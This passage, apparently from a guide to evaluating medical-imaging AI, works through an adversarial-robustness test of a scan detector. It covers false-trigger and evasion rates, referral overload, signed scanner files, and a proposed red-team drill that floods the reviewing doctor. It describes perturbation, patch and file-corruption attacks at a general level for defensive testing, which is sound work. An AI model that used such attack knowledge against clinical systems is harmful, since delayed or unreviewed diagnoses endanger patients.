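| False-trigger rate | 68% (340 of 500 familiar scans rejected); 5% without an attack |
| Normal referrals | 24 of 400 scans a night, or 6% |
| Fallback's capacity | 40 referred scans a night, or 10% |
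| Referrals under attack | 360 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.68 ≈ 49 a night |
| Pass marks, set in advance | Evasion rate of at most 20%; referrals under attack within capacity |
| Result | Fails both |

With q = 10%, the highest tolerable false-trigger rate is (0.10 − 0.9 × 0.06)/0.10, or 46%. The provider could harden the detector until the rate falls below that, or tell hospitals that they need enough staff for about 49 referrals a night. Because the test used 500 scans, the measured 68% could be off by about four percentage points, so planning for 51 referrals would be safer, though a stronger attack could still cause more.

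Loosening the threshold might also bring referrals within capacity, but it would raise the evasion rate, which is already more than twice the limit. Any change to τ therefore requires repeating both halves of the test, as does retraining the model or adding a new type of scanner. The draft has a heading for "life cycle triggers" that could cover these retests.

The provider might instead propose an alternative measure, such as having each scanner digitally sign its files so that the software can refuse any that someone has altered in transit. That would stop this attacker if they can reach only the hospital's network, but not if they control the scanner. An attacker on the network could also damage the files so that the software refuses them all, which delays the scans without involving the detector. The draft leaves that kind of attack to conventional cybersecurity standards.

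The record has two gaps that a provider could close with further tests. The budget covers only small changes to every pixel, so a bright mark in one corner of the scan needs its own row. The capacity of 40 is also an estimate that has not been tested. In a drill, evaluators could send the doctor 49 referrals in one night, include a few urgent cases, and measure how long those wait. They could then submit altered novel scans while the queue is full, to see whether the hospital's staff start accepting the software's answers without a review. This drill would fit under the draft's heading for "composite and red-team testing".
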